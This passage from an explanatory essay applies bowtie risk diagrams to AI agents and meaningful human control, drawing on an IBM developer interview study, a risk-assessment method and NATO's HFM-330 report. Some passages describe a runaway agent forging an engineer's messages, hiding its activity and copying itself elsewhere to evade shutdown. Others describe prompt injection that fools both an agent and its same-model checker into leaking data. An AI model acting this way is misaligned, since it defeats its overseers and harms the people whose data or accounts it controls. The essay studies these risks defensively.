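The rescue depends on several things that the diagram does not show. An engineer has to learn of the problem from records that the agent cannot alter. Someone must be on duty with the authority to close an account that the rest of the business may depend on. The engineer also needs enough time to act, because if the agent rents a server every minute, a 20-minute delay means 20 more servers. Finally, the provider must be able to tell the engineer's real requests from messages that the agent sends in the engineer's name.

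Finally, the agent must not be running anywhere else, because closing the account would not stop a copy on another company's computers. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a permanent version of this problem, in which a developer can no longer withdraw a model because its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) have been published or stolen.

These conditions repeat the detect-decide-act test and add that every part must be out of the agent's reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly evaluates any safeguard by whether it addresses the particular mechanism and remains effective in the conditions the analyst is considering. A person watching a screen may be a good safeguard against an agent that makes clumsy mistakes but a poor one against an agent that has learned to produce reassuring reports.

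A narrower top event would help, such as "the agent continues to act after an authorised command to stop", which a company can test for. The analyst could then list recovery barriers that do not rely on the stop command, including closing the account, disconnecting the network and having the provider enforce a spending limit, which would work even if no staff were available to respond.

If an AI system has escaped every means of stopping it, there may be no recovery barriers to list. An empty right-hand side would be more useful than a reassuring one, because it would show that everything depends on prevention. Touzet and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by comparing five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees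 for current AI models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that an engineer can inspect. The researchers therefore call for work on AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

### What 35 developers wrote down

Ordinary AI products offer a more practical test of the diagram. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports on interviews with 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams. Each was working on an agent for users, most often in customer support, information technology or the company's own services. One agent handled bank transactions.

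The interviews took place online and lasted about an hour. Towards the end, each developer drew a bowtie on a shared whiteboard for one risk that the team had already tried to reduce. The developer put the risk in the centre, then added its causes, the controls that addressed them, the consequences, and finally the controls that limited the consequences. The researchers used the diagrams and the conversation to classify the controls. These were some of the most common, along with two that matter for human oversight and automatic stopping:

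| Control | Developers who mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making behaviour more predictable | 15 | Replacing free planning with a fixed workflow |
| Checking actions and results | 14 | A second AI model reviews the agent's explanation |
| Usual software practices | 14 | Backups, monitoring and code review |
| Making behaviour visible to users | 13 | Showing the sources of an answer |
| Filtering data | 11 | Replacing personal details with dummy data |
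| Access control | 9 | Never using a confidential database and a web search together |
| Human approval or revision | 7 | Asking the user before deleting a policy |
| Time limits | 3 | Stopping an agent after too many attempts |

Some of these would count as barriers. A time limit is one, and so is a request for confirmation before a deletion, as long as the user understands what the agent is about to delete and the agent cannot proceed without an answer. Some developers also made the agent's actions reversible, which is a recovery barrier, though two of them noted that not every action can be undone. Other entries only support barriers or inform people, such as a disclaimer about possible mistakes, which the developer who had used it called "a crappy solution".

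The most common control in the table, a fixed workflow, reduces the hazard itself rather than acting as a barrier, much as a depot could reduce its risk by storing less petrol. Companies build agents because they can act freely and adapt, but the developers often made them safer by taking away some of that freedom. Lee and colleagues consider this the central tension in the developers' work. A bowtie shows this trade-off poorly because it takes the size of the hazard as given.

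Thirteen developers said that mature controls did not exist yet. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, for example because nobody could say what a correct answer from a legal agent would look like. Fifteen described risks that lay in other teams' components or that they considered somebody else's job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, and the tool's owners did not see fixing it as a priority. The developers paid little attention to effects on jobs and users' privacy.

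Part of that last gap may come from the procedure. The developers could draw a bowtie only for a risk that their team had tried to reduce, so a risk that everybody had ignored could not be at the centre. The counts may also understate how many products had a given control. For example, a developer who did not mention time limits may have had them in the product but chosen a risk to which they were irrelevant. The paper groups the controls by purpose, not by side of the diagram, so it doesn't show how many were recovery barriers.

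An interview study like this can show what developers think of when asked about a risk and where they feel helpless, but not whether the controls work or how common they are elsewhere. All the participants came from one company and had experience of reducing risks, so developers in general may well have thought about risks less.

### When the same kind of model does the checking

Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were unreliable. Many of the controls, including data filters and programs that judge an agent's work, ran on language models like the one inside the agent. As one developer put it, such a control introduces "another point of failure".

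The danger is that the agent and its checker fail together, not that the checker adds a point of failure, since every barrier can fail. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 1,000 would be harmful. Its developers test a checker on examples of harmful actions that people wrote for the test, and it catches 90 per cent, so they expect 100 harmful actions a month to get through. But suppose that 40 per cent of the agent's own harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so that it approves all of them. Then those 400 get through, along with a tenth of the other 600, for a total of 460. The developers' estimate is less than a quarter of the true figure, even though the test was accurate for the examples in it.

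An attacker can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. If the checker reads it too, the instructions may work on both.

Using a different model for the checker should help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and they may have been trained on much of the same text. A barrier that doesn't use a language model is often better. The developers worried about access rules, for example. An agent may disobey a rule given as an instruction, but if the database itself blocks the request, the agent's understanding of the rule no longer matters. Similarly, the emergency brake in Vanderbilt University's simulated car relied on radar, not on the neural network that steered.

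Developers cannot always keep AI out of the barriers, because some agents act too fast, or do work too specialised, for people to check every step. Gipiškis and colleagues include AI-assisted oversight in their catalogue for this reason, but mark it as experimental. A developer who has to rely on it should at least name the model behind each barrier in the bowtie, so that readers can see when barriers depend on the same model. Similarly, Lee and colleagues propose a design document that would help teams record whether a control is itself an agent and can fail in the same ways as the system it governs.

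### Threats that nobody can list

The other difficulty is identifying the ways an AI system could fail, which the analyst must do before drawing any barriers. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observe that older methods of risk assessment assume people can specify most failures in advance. A team that knows a petrol depot can list most of the ways a tank could overflow, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of tasks, and its users keep finding new ones. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

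A preventive barrier usually addresses a particular threat, so an analyst who overlooks a threat may also overlook the barrier it needs. A recovery barrier acts after the top event, whatever caused it. Closing the cloud account would stop the runaway agent whether it had misread an instruction or an attacker had taken it over. An analyst who doubts the list of threats has good reason to put more effort into recovery barriers, and into preventive barriers that work against many threats at once, such as limits on what an agent can reach.

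Wisakanto and colleagues try to improve the list itself. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear plant or a spacecraft might fail. They accept that nobody can enumerate every harm from AI. Instead, their assessors work through a structured list of the system's features and of the parts of society it could affect. The list has four main categories:

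- **Capabilities**, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge**, such as knowledge of biology or computer security.
- **Affordances**, the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act.
- **Impact domains**, the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer.

For each item, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from the system succeeding at something dangerous as well as harm from its mistakes. In the more thorough versions, they also examine pairs of items. For example, knowledge of computer security may be fairly harmless in a system that can only answer questions, but not in one that can log in to a company's servers.

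The assessors then trace pathways forwards from a feature of the system and backwards from a harm. In one example, an attacker plants a misleading document in the collection that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instructions hidden inside, and sends confidential data to an outsider. A bowtie also combines forward and backward reasoning, one in each half, but these pathways have no top event where they all meet. They also have no separate place for barriers, which appear mainly as steps where a safeguard fails.

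To estimate the likelihood of a pathway, the assessors break it into steps:

probability of harm = P(the capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the result is 0.001, or one in 1,000. Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before it, so the calculation can include links between steps that a simple bowtie calculation would miss. Test results can help to estimate a single step. For instance, a red team might get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of its attempts, though real attackers may be more or less skilled. The assessors choose one of nine bands of likelihood rather than an exact probability. They also choose one of six levels of severity, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. They must record their evidence and assumptions.

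This search is more systematic than a brainstorming session, and the broad bands avoid the false precision of an exact figure. But the structured list only helps people imagine threats, so it will still miss any that none of the assessors can imagine. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on expert judgement, that two teams may get different answers, and that a forecast of an event that has never happened is hard to check. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and needs details that companies often keep secret. When the paper appeared, the method's workbook was an early version in its first user tests.

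The workbook's method of combining results may also hide risk. Its headline figure is the highest risk level of any single pathway, which prevents a serious danger from being averaged out. But if 100 independent pathways could each cause the same harm with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 per cent, while the headline figure is the same as for one pathway. A separate table counts the pathways at each level, so a careful reader could notice the accumulation.

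The method offers less help with barriers that use the same AI model as the hazard. An assessor who knows that an agent and its checker share a model can raise their estimate of the conditional probability that the checker fails. Discovering that they share one is harder, especially when different companies supply the two systems and neither discloses which model it uses. Wisakanto and colleagues leave to future research the methods for identifying and modelling failures common to several AI systems.

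## The holistic bow-tie model of human control, 2022 to 2024

In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) put the person who oversees the system at the centre of their model. In other bowties for AI, that person is at most one barrier among several. They kept the outline of the diagram but used it to map how people steer machines, from a single operator to the whole planet. Frank Flemisch works on human-machine systems at the Fraunhofer institute FKIE in Germany, and the nine co-authors include researchers from the Netherlands and France.

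The papers are about meaningful human control, which means that people's influence over a system is informed, timely and strong enough for them to be accountable for the result. The term predates the model and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

### Control that people can answer for

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began publishing papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over every individual attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the discussion. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be part of the process without having any useful control. For example, a soldier who presses the fire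 button whenever a light comes on may have no idea what the weapon is about to hit.

Many governments were more receptive to meaningful human control than to calls for a ban. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: the phrase left room for weapons with some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and nobody had to define "autonomy". But engineers could not tell from the phrase what to build. Lawyers still have a similar complaint, and *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) describes the concept as relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice.

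Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make the concept more exact with two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For example, if a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must detect any children at the target and hold its fire. If the commander's reasons change, the weapon's behaviour must change too.

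A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons can also be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, so a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit against its passenger's wishes may still be under meaningful human control.

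The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible. An organisation can fail this condition without anybody intending harm. For example, the programmers may know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

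The outcome can still be bad when both conditions are met. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is to blame for that reason.

### From one controller to a team

A drawing of one operator and one machine would not show the gap between the programmers and the commanders. Flemisch and colleagues therefore build their model in six steps, starting with a single controller and adding people, machines and institutions.

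The first step is a feedback loop, an idea taken from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. An agent, either a person or a computer, perceives a situation, thinks, acts and then perceives the effect. The agent has control if its influence is strong enough to keep the situation where the agent wants it or move it there. The drawing has only two kinds of situation, "good" and "bad", a division described in the chapter as its strongest oversimplification. The agent's values determine which situations are good, and other people affected by the same machine may disagree.

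Influence can also end before the effect occurs. The chapter's oldest example is a set of wooden throwing spears from Schöningen, Germany, which are about 300,000 years old. A hunter can aim a spear, but nobody can correct its course once it is in the air.

The second step divides the loop into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These stages come from John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, and military writers call them the OODA loop. They closely resemble the detect-decide-act test for a barrier, but add a separate stage for orienting, which means interpreting what was observed. This addition is useful because an operator can detect a signal but misread it, as when someone at a petrol depot hears the overfill alarm and takes it for another false alarm.

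This step also includes a judgement made in hindsight. The example is an air-defence officer who must decide, on the advice of an AI system, whether to shoot down an aircraft. Either decision may turn out to be right or wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 unidentified aircraft are hostile. Following the AI system's advice alone, the officer fires at five harmless aircraft and fails to fire at one hostile one. If a second source must confirm each identification, the officer fires at only one harmless aircraft but fails to fire at three hostile ones.

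A risk bowtie centred on an attack on a harmless aircraft would show the second source as a good barrier, while one centred on a missed attacker would show it as a condition that weakens the defence. The holistic model has the advantage of showing both errors in one picture, but it offers no way to weigh one against the other.

In the third step, several people act together. A tank commander may use a separate sight to find the next target while the gunner aims at the current one. The commander does most of the observing and deciding, the gunner fires, and they need a shared understanding of the task.

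The fourth step adds machines to the team. The person and the machine each have an OODA loop, and the two may run at different speeds and with different biases. To work together, each partner has to do four further things:

- observe the other
- notice when their actions interfere
- resolve the interference
- settle who does what

In a car, the driver and the automation can interact through the steering wheel, because the automation can sense the driver's push and the driver can feel the automation's. Flemisch and colleagues also warn that too much negotiation makes cooperation less useful, that close cooperation can make people dependent on the machine, and that a person working with a much faster machine may simply follow it.

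### A critical situation and everything around it

The chapter introduces the bowtie at the fifth step. It notes that some moments matter more than others, and that the ancient Greeks had separate words for passing time and the moment of opportunity. It credits the chemical industry with a diagram that puts such a moment in the middle. Flemisch and colleagues place an "essential situation" at the centre, with what leads up to it on the left and what follows on the right.

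They present this as a way to use bowties in foresight as well as for analysing past accidents. Companies were already using bowties in foresight, since a safety case is about accidents that have not happened. The new feature is that the centre can be any situation the analyst considers essential, or even a part of the system, instead of only a loss of control.

The sixth step nests the situation inside larger and larger levels. For the air-defence officer, these might contain:

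| Level | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Human-machine system | The officer and the AI adviser |
| System of systems | Radars, missile batteries and aircraft that share data |
| Organisation | The armed force that trains the officer and plans the shifts |
| Society | The parliament that pays for the system and the public that judges its use |
| Earth | Other states, and airlines whose routes cross the area |
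| Space | Satellites that supply positions and warnings |

A system of systems is a group of systems that different people run independently but that together behave in ways none of them would alone. Stock trading is one of the chapter's examples of how far the effects can spread. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs around the world helped cause a "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that happened too fast for people to manage.

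Flemisch and colleagues first propose a sensible limit for the model, the scale beyond which the analysts expect no substantial effects. By that rule, many studies could end at the organisation or the regulator. They then decide that a holistic model should cover at least the whole Earth, and add a box for space, partly because the sun affects the planet and partly because people explore space. A box that appears in every diagram cannot help an analyst decide what is relevant. Rasmussen's older hierarchy, which ended at government, was more informative about the links between levels because it showed what passed down, such as laws and budgets, and what came back up.

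Four layers cut across the levels. The physical layer contains bodies, machines and their surroundings. The cognitive layer depends on the physical layer and contains perception, thought and judgement, including those that people and computers carry out together. The ethical layer concerns values, and the legal layer concerns rules and liability. In the air-defence example, the radar's range belongs to the physical layer, and the officer's trust in the AI adviser belongs to the cognitive layer. The risk to civilians that a country will accept belongs to the ethical layer, and the law of armed conflict belongs to the legal layer.

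Combining the four layers with the six levels gives an analyst a checklist of 24 combinations. The analyst could ask, for instance, how the armed force as an organisation thinks about the AI adviser, and find that headquarters still relies on test results for an older version. But the chapter discusses only the physical and cognitive layers at some length. It covers the ethical layer only briefly, and includes the legal layer in the drawing without explaining how it works.

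### Control in the moment and control in advance

Direct control works through a real-time control loop. A driver with both hands on the wheel has direct control, and so does a president who watches a distant raid live from the White House and can call it off.

Indirect control works through decisions that people made earlier. Flemisch and colleagues use the example of rules of engagement, the instructions on when armed forces may use force. Societies and military organisations write the rules, then train people to follow them or build them into machines. Somebody applies them in a particular situation, and afterwards a court may examine what happened. In the diagram, the writing and training are on the left, the decision is in the centre and the court is on the right.

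Suppose a rule forbids firing at an aircraft on a published airline route unless two independent sources identify it as hostile. The rule can guide the officer's decision without the people who wrote it being involved at the time. If an enemy starts sending drones along airline routes, those people cannot respond until reports reach them and they change the rule. This feedback loop may take months to close, and until then the officer must follow the old rule.

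Under the industrial method, a written rule is not a barrier, because it cannot stop a missile. It may qualify as one if engineers build it into the launcher, so that the launcher stays locked until two sources agree. The holistic model classes both the written rule and the lock as indirect control, so the category does not show whether a rule is physically enforced, which matters to anyone relying on it.

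Flemisch and colleagues accept that indirect control weakens as the delay grows and the situation becomes more complex, until the result is so unpredictable that most people would no longer call it control. One response is to confine a weapon to a certain area and treat the commander's informed decision to use it there as sufficient. They think this could lead to a deadlock if the law required meaningful control as well as effective control. They prefer to divide control by time scale into tactical control in the moment, operational control over a limited area and period, and strategic control over a larger area and longer period. These categories don't specify how slow a control loop can be before it no longer counts as control.

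Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the two main positions in a central dispute about autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a scholar of military law, holds that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets before they deploy the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, but doubt that current procedures are enough. Before deploying such a weapon, a general would have to consider its accuracy, the civilians nearby, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well they had trained. An official procedure that requires the general to understand all this does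 not guarantee that the general will.

The dispute is partly about how much the surroundings can change between the decision and the effect. Commanders can foresee most of what a weapon will encounter if they approve it for an hour over open sea, but not if they approve it for a week over a city, however carefully they follow the procedure.

### Accountable without being able to act

The holistic model includes a chain that runs from ability through authority, autonomy and control to accountability. Ability covers the skill, information, tools and time that a person needs. Authority is permission to take control, and autonomy is enough freedom from outside interference to use that permission. Control is the resulting influence. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome, and Flemisch and colleagues argue that it should fall only on people who have enough of the other four.

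Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, state the same idea as a rule of thumb, which they take from Flemisch's earlier work:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. A machine can have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility.

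Suppose a self-driving car relies on its driver to step in, but sounds a warning only two seconds before a collision, and the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the danger and steer away. The driver has the authority to take over and will be held responsible for the crash, but cannot prevent it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system that somebody else designed, as the front of a car absorbs the force of an impact.

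The manufacturer could warn the driver earlier or have the car brake by itself. If it can do neither, responsibility should move to the people who decided to sell the car in that condition. Telling the driver to pay more attention would help little, because people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work, and their driving skills fade with disuse.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs the list that an AI system recommends. Even with a whole afternoon, the manager cannot judge the list without having assessed the candidates. An organisation that allows only ten minutes for 200 names takes away the manager's ability to judge the list, even though the manager still has the authority to decide.

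Abbink and colleagues explain that the law can attach duties to people who are in control, but it has to establish by some independent test that they really are. Simply declaring somebody in control so that a victim always has a person to sue would not be enough.

The rule of thumb is a good test for bad arrangements, such as the car, which fails it by three seconds. It is less useful for close cases, because there is no common scale for measuring ability, authority and responsibility, and Flemisch and colleagues do not offer one. They regard meaningful human control as a "cluster concept", a balance among several relationships with no strict definition. This view is more flexible than the two necessary conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but it means that two inspectors could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether anyone was in control of it.

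van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, take a more practical course. They too hold that control is not all or nothing and depends on the setting and on the competence of the people and machines in it. They describe five patterns for sharing work between people and machines. Jurriaan van Diggelen is also one of the co-authors of the holistic model, and a small set of patterns gives a designer something definite to choose between.

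### The same decision in two diagrams

The air-defence officer's decision shows how far the holistic model has moved from a risk bowtie. In a risk bowtie, the hazard could be a missile battery operating near an airline route, and the top event could be the launch of a missile at an airliner, because the crew then no longer controls the missile but it has not yet hit anything. One threat is that the AI adviser labels the airliner as hostile, and the locked launcher is a preventive barrier against that threat. A command that destroys the missile in flight is a recovery barrier if someone can send it in time.

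In the holistic model, the centre would be the officer deciding whether to fire. The left side would contain the officer's training, the rules of engagement, the design of the AI adviser and the politics behind all three. The right side would contain the result of the shot, the inquiry and any change to the rules.

| Part | Risk bowtie | Holistic bow-tie model |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | One top event, at which control is already lost | An essential situation, in which someone may still have control |
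| Left side | Threats that could each cause the top event, with preventive barriers | Anything that leads up to the situation |
| Right side | Harmful consequences, with recovery barriers | Anything that comes into play afterwards, good or bad |
| Barriers | Required, and subject to tests | Not required |
| Lines | Paths from cause to harm | Influences of many kinds, in both directions |
| Calculation | Possible, with frequencies and failure probabilities | None |

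The most important difference is that the holistic model centres on the moment when people try to exercise control, while a risk bowtie centres on the moment when they lose it. In a risk bowtie, the officer who observes, interprets, decides and acts would be an active barrier. The holistic model makes that single barrier the centre of the diagram and adds the world around it. It therefore has more in common with the lower-level bowties of the 2018 industrial guidance, which examine why a single barrier might fail, than with an ordinary bowtie for a petrol tank.

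The holistic model also resembles the control structure in STPA, Leveson's method of safety analysis, which has controllers, feedback and levels up to the regulator. But it lacks STPA's next step, a set procedure for finding unsafe commands, so two teams with the same diagram might examine quite different things.

Because the holistic model drops the barriers, gaps in its diagram are harder to interpret. In a risk bowtie, an empty line is a warning that nothing stands between a threat and the top event. In the holistic model, an empty space could mean that there is no defence, that there is no influence, or that the analyst had not thought about it. A crowded left side does not mean that the officer is well protected either, because the entries may share a weakness.

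The holistic model can include factors that a bowtie omits or represents awkwardly. Public pressure to deploy a weapon quickly cannot be a threat in a bowtie, because it does not launch a missile by itself, but it may have shortened the officer's training. In the holistic model, an analyst can draw that link without treating public pressure as a barrier or a sufficient cause.

### A fork is not a bowtie

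Flemisch and colleagues connect the centre of their diagram to bifurcation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a small change in a parameter can transform a system's behaviour. A standard example, which is simpler than anything in the chapter, is:

dx/dt = rx − x³

Here x is the state of the system, t is time, and r is an adjustable parameter. When r is negative, x returns to zero after a push in either direction. When r is positive, zero is no longer stable, and x moves to either √r or −√r. If r is 1, for example, a starting value of 0.01 leads to 1 and a starting value of −0.01 leads to −1. In the chapter, this illustrates a critical situation, where a tiny push decides between two lasting outcomes.

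The comparison conveys why a detail can matter so much, but it does not support the diagram. Flemisch and colleagues concede that nobody can yet describe such points quantitatively for systems made up of people and technology. An analyst would need an equation for the officer, the AI adviser and the armed force, and a parameter with a critical value, and without these "bifurcation" means little more than "turning point".

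The chapter also conflates chaos with bifurcation. One of its examples, the butterfly whose wingbeat sets off a distant tornado, illustrates chaos, in which systems that start in nearly identical states diverge even though every parameter stays the same. In a bifurcation, a parameter passes a critical value and the set of possible long-term outcomes changes. A safety manager could try to prevent a bifurcation by keeping the parameter r below zero, but would have to correct a chaotic system's course repeatedly, because no forecast would stay accurate for long.

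The shapes do not match either. A diagram of the equation has one line that splits like a fork. A bowtie has many lines that meet at the centre before they spread out again, and bifurcation theory has nothing that corresponds to the bowtie's left half. Many top events also involve no bifurcation. A petrol tank, for example, overflows because the level passes the rim, while the flow into it stays the same.

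Borrowing the bowtie would be more valuable if it helped an analyst find the right centre. Designers of risk bowties have a working rule for placing the top event. In the holistic model, the centre is the situation that determines the fate of the whole system, which people can often identify only in hindsight. An investigator who knows that the officer fired at an airliner will naturally put the decision to fire in the middle. Before the event, the essential situation might have seemed to be the purchase of the AI adviser or the choice to leave the air route open.

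Flemisch and colleagues call the diagram "a rough mindmap" that is not exact about time. Such a map is useful if it reminds people of things they might forget, but they also want it to show causal relationships, which is a stronger claim and could be wrong. If an analyst draws an arrow from public opinion to the officer's decision, a reader should be able to ask for evidence that a change in opinion would have changed the decision. The chapter gives no rule for what an arrow means or what would justify one. Rasmussen's AcciMaps, the multi-level maps of past accidents, have a similar weakness, although they begin with an accident that investigators can study.

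When the model is used as a mind map, users may stretch the level that interests them or enlarge it in a separate drawing, but they should never remove the other levels completely. For example, a team redesigning the officer's screen would keep a narrow band for the organisation and society, as a reminder that staffing and law may undo its work.

### Cognitive warfare and the evidence so far

The model's most developed application is to cognitive warfare, which Flemisch wrote about in 2022 for a NATO research group. The chapter reproduces the diagram from that work. Cognitive warfare means trying to gain an advantage by changing how an opponent's people think and decide. In the diagram, arrows point from an adversary to NATO's cognitive layer at several levels. They represent attempts to corrupt trust, reduce transparency and undermine authority, so that people and machines no longer work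 well together in combat or in defending computer networks.

This subject suits the model rather well. Suppose an adversary spreads a false report that the AI adviser often mistakes airliners for bombers. The officer begins to ignore its correct warnings, headquarters adds checks that slow every decision, and the public demands that the army switch the system off. This is a common-cause failure, because one campaign has weakened several defences at once. An analyst using a risk bowtie would have to remember to add the same small note under each affected barrier, whereas the layer that crosses every level gives the shared cause one obvious place.

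But the diagram cannot show whether the campaign would work, which level would fail first or how the army should respond. Losing trust is also not always harmful. If the adviser really did mistake airliners for bombers, it would be safer for an officer to trust it less. Flemisch and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the chapter when they call for "calibrated" trust, which matches the system's reliability.

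The chapter reports no test of the model, by experiment or by comparison with another method. It states that the proof of the model is in its use, and offers the drawings for others to change and share. Abbink and colleagues, who edited the handbook containing the chapter, write that the map contributes to a better balance between global and local perspectives. This is not an outside assessment, because two of the editors, David Abbink and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, also co-authored the model.

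*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a set of operating principles and a general framework in response to the number of seemingly diverging approaches to putting meaningful human control into practice. It places people and organisations at different distances from the technology, much as the holistic model places them at different levels. This similarity suggests fairly wide agreement in the field that a wider view is needed, but it is not evidence that the bow-tie shape helps.

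Researchers could test the holistic diagram without much difficulty by giving several teams the same description of an AI system, along with the diagram for some teams and a plain list of the levels for others. They could compare how many real weaknesses each team found and whether teams with the same tool found the same ones. If the teams with the list did as well, the bow-tie shape would add nothing useful to the analysis. Use of the model within NATO would be weaker evidence of its value, because Flemisch and colleagues developed it partly in discussions with NATO research groups.

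## NATO's 2025 report and the layers of AI oversight

HFM-330, a research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, spent four years studying how people can keep control of military AI, and included the holistic model in its final report. Its members included Flemisch, Baltzer and van Diggelen, who had co-written the chapter on the model. The group also drafted requirements that engineers could test a system against, which were not in the chapter.

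### Six dimensions of control

NATO first set up an exploratory team to clarify terms such as "meaningful human control". In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives and nine nouns that people combine to name the idea, which gives 45 possible names, such as "sufficient human supervision" and "appropriate human judgment". They also explain a newer term, "nominal human control", for an arrangement in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no influence. Both work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Boardman belonged to HFM-330.

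An early paper co-written by Boardman described human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that lead to the best possible operational outcomes. Under HFM-330's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later. This is an improvement because the old wording tied control to success, and an officer can be fully in control and still lose a battle. The new description is also closer to what a barrier does, because it includes prevention.

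The working description builds on six dimensions that the exploratory team had proposed. For the air-defence officer who must decide whether to fire on the advice of an AI system, they raise these questions:

| Dimension | Question about the officer |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the officer choose any of the possible courses of action, including waiting? |
| Ability to influence the system | Can the officer overrule the AI adviser, or limit in advance what it may do? |
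| Time | Is there time to take in the information, decide and act? |
| Understanding of the situation | Does the officer know what is in the air and where it is going? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the officer know where the adviser's identification came from and how reliable it is? |
| Ability to predict | Can the officer foresee how the adviser will behave in bad weather or under jamming? |

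Each dimension is a matter of degree and can change during an operation. In bowtie terms, the dimensions are used to assess a barrier that includes a person. The first three determine whether the officer can do anything about a problem, and the last three determine whether the officer can detect it and interpret it correctly.

Improving one dimension can make another worse. Suppose the officer has 40 seconds to decide, and engineers add an explanation of each identification that takes 25 seconds to read. The officer understands the system better but has only 15 seconds left for everything else. An inspector who averaged six scores might record an improvement. The working description suggests a stricter rule than averaging, because a choice has to be informed, timely and influential at once. An officer who understands everything but has no time therefore has no control. Boardman and McNeish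 do not give a formula for combining the dimensions.

### Requirements with blanks to fill in

For each dimension, HFM-330 drafted at least one requirement that a buyer could include in a specification and check before accepting a system. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. Each project has to work out the parts in square brackets for itself.

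For the air-defence system, a project might require at least 40 seconds between the adviser's identification and the last moment for a decision, and require 19 out of 20 trained officers to finish within that time in a simulator with a realistic number of aircraft. These figures are invented, but requirements this specific would make it possible for the system to fail a test. Until somebody fills in the brackets in the draft, "sufficient time" is no more exact than "meaningful control". The draft at least requires the people who write the acceptance test to decide how much time is sufficient before anyone uses the system.

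A test covers only the conditions its designers chose. Boardman and McNeish name two problems that need more work. The first is how to reassess human control quickly during an operation when the surroundings, the chain of command or the AI system itself has changed. The second is that people may control each system separately and still lose control when several systems interact.

### What the group published

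The NATO Science and Technology Organization published *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* in December 2025. NATO announced it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The introduction raises the questions of when people exercise control (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. It also distinguishes older planning and search algorithms from deep learning, generative AI and AI distributed across several systems.

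The first scenario in the report is an armed ground robot in a tunnel, where real-time control is difficult because rock and concrete block radio signals. Boardman and McNeish give lost communications as one reason nobody may be able to supervise a system while it acts. They add that events may move too fast, one person may have too many systems to watch, and the information may be too complex to follow.

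A commander would then have to exercise control beforehand, for instance by limiting the robot to one section of the tunnel for 20 minutes and setting conditions under which it must stop. One draft requirement that applies here is to have enough information about the likely situation while the system acts without supervision. If civilians may be sheltering around the next bend, nobody can supply that information reliably. A commander who sent the robot in anyway could follow every procedure and still have very little control over whom it shot.

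The report identifies 17 methods for keeping control. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a summary of NATO's press release, says they range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training. It also gives the group's conclusion that no solution works everywhere and that people with a stake in a system should help design it from the early stages.

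### Four methods on the holistic model

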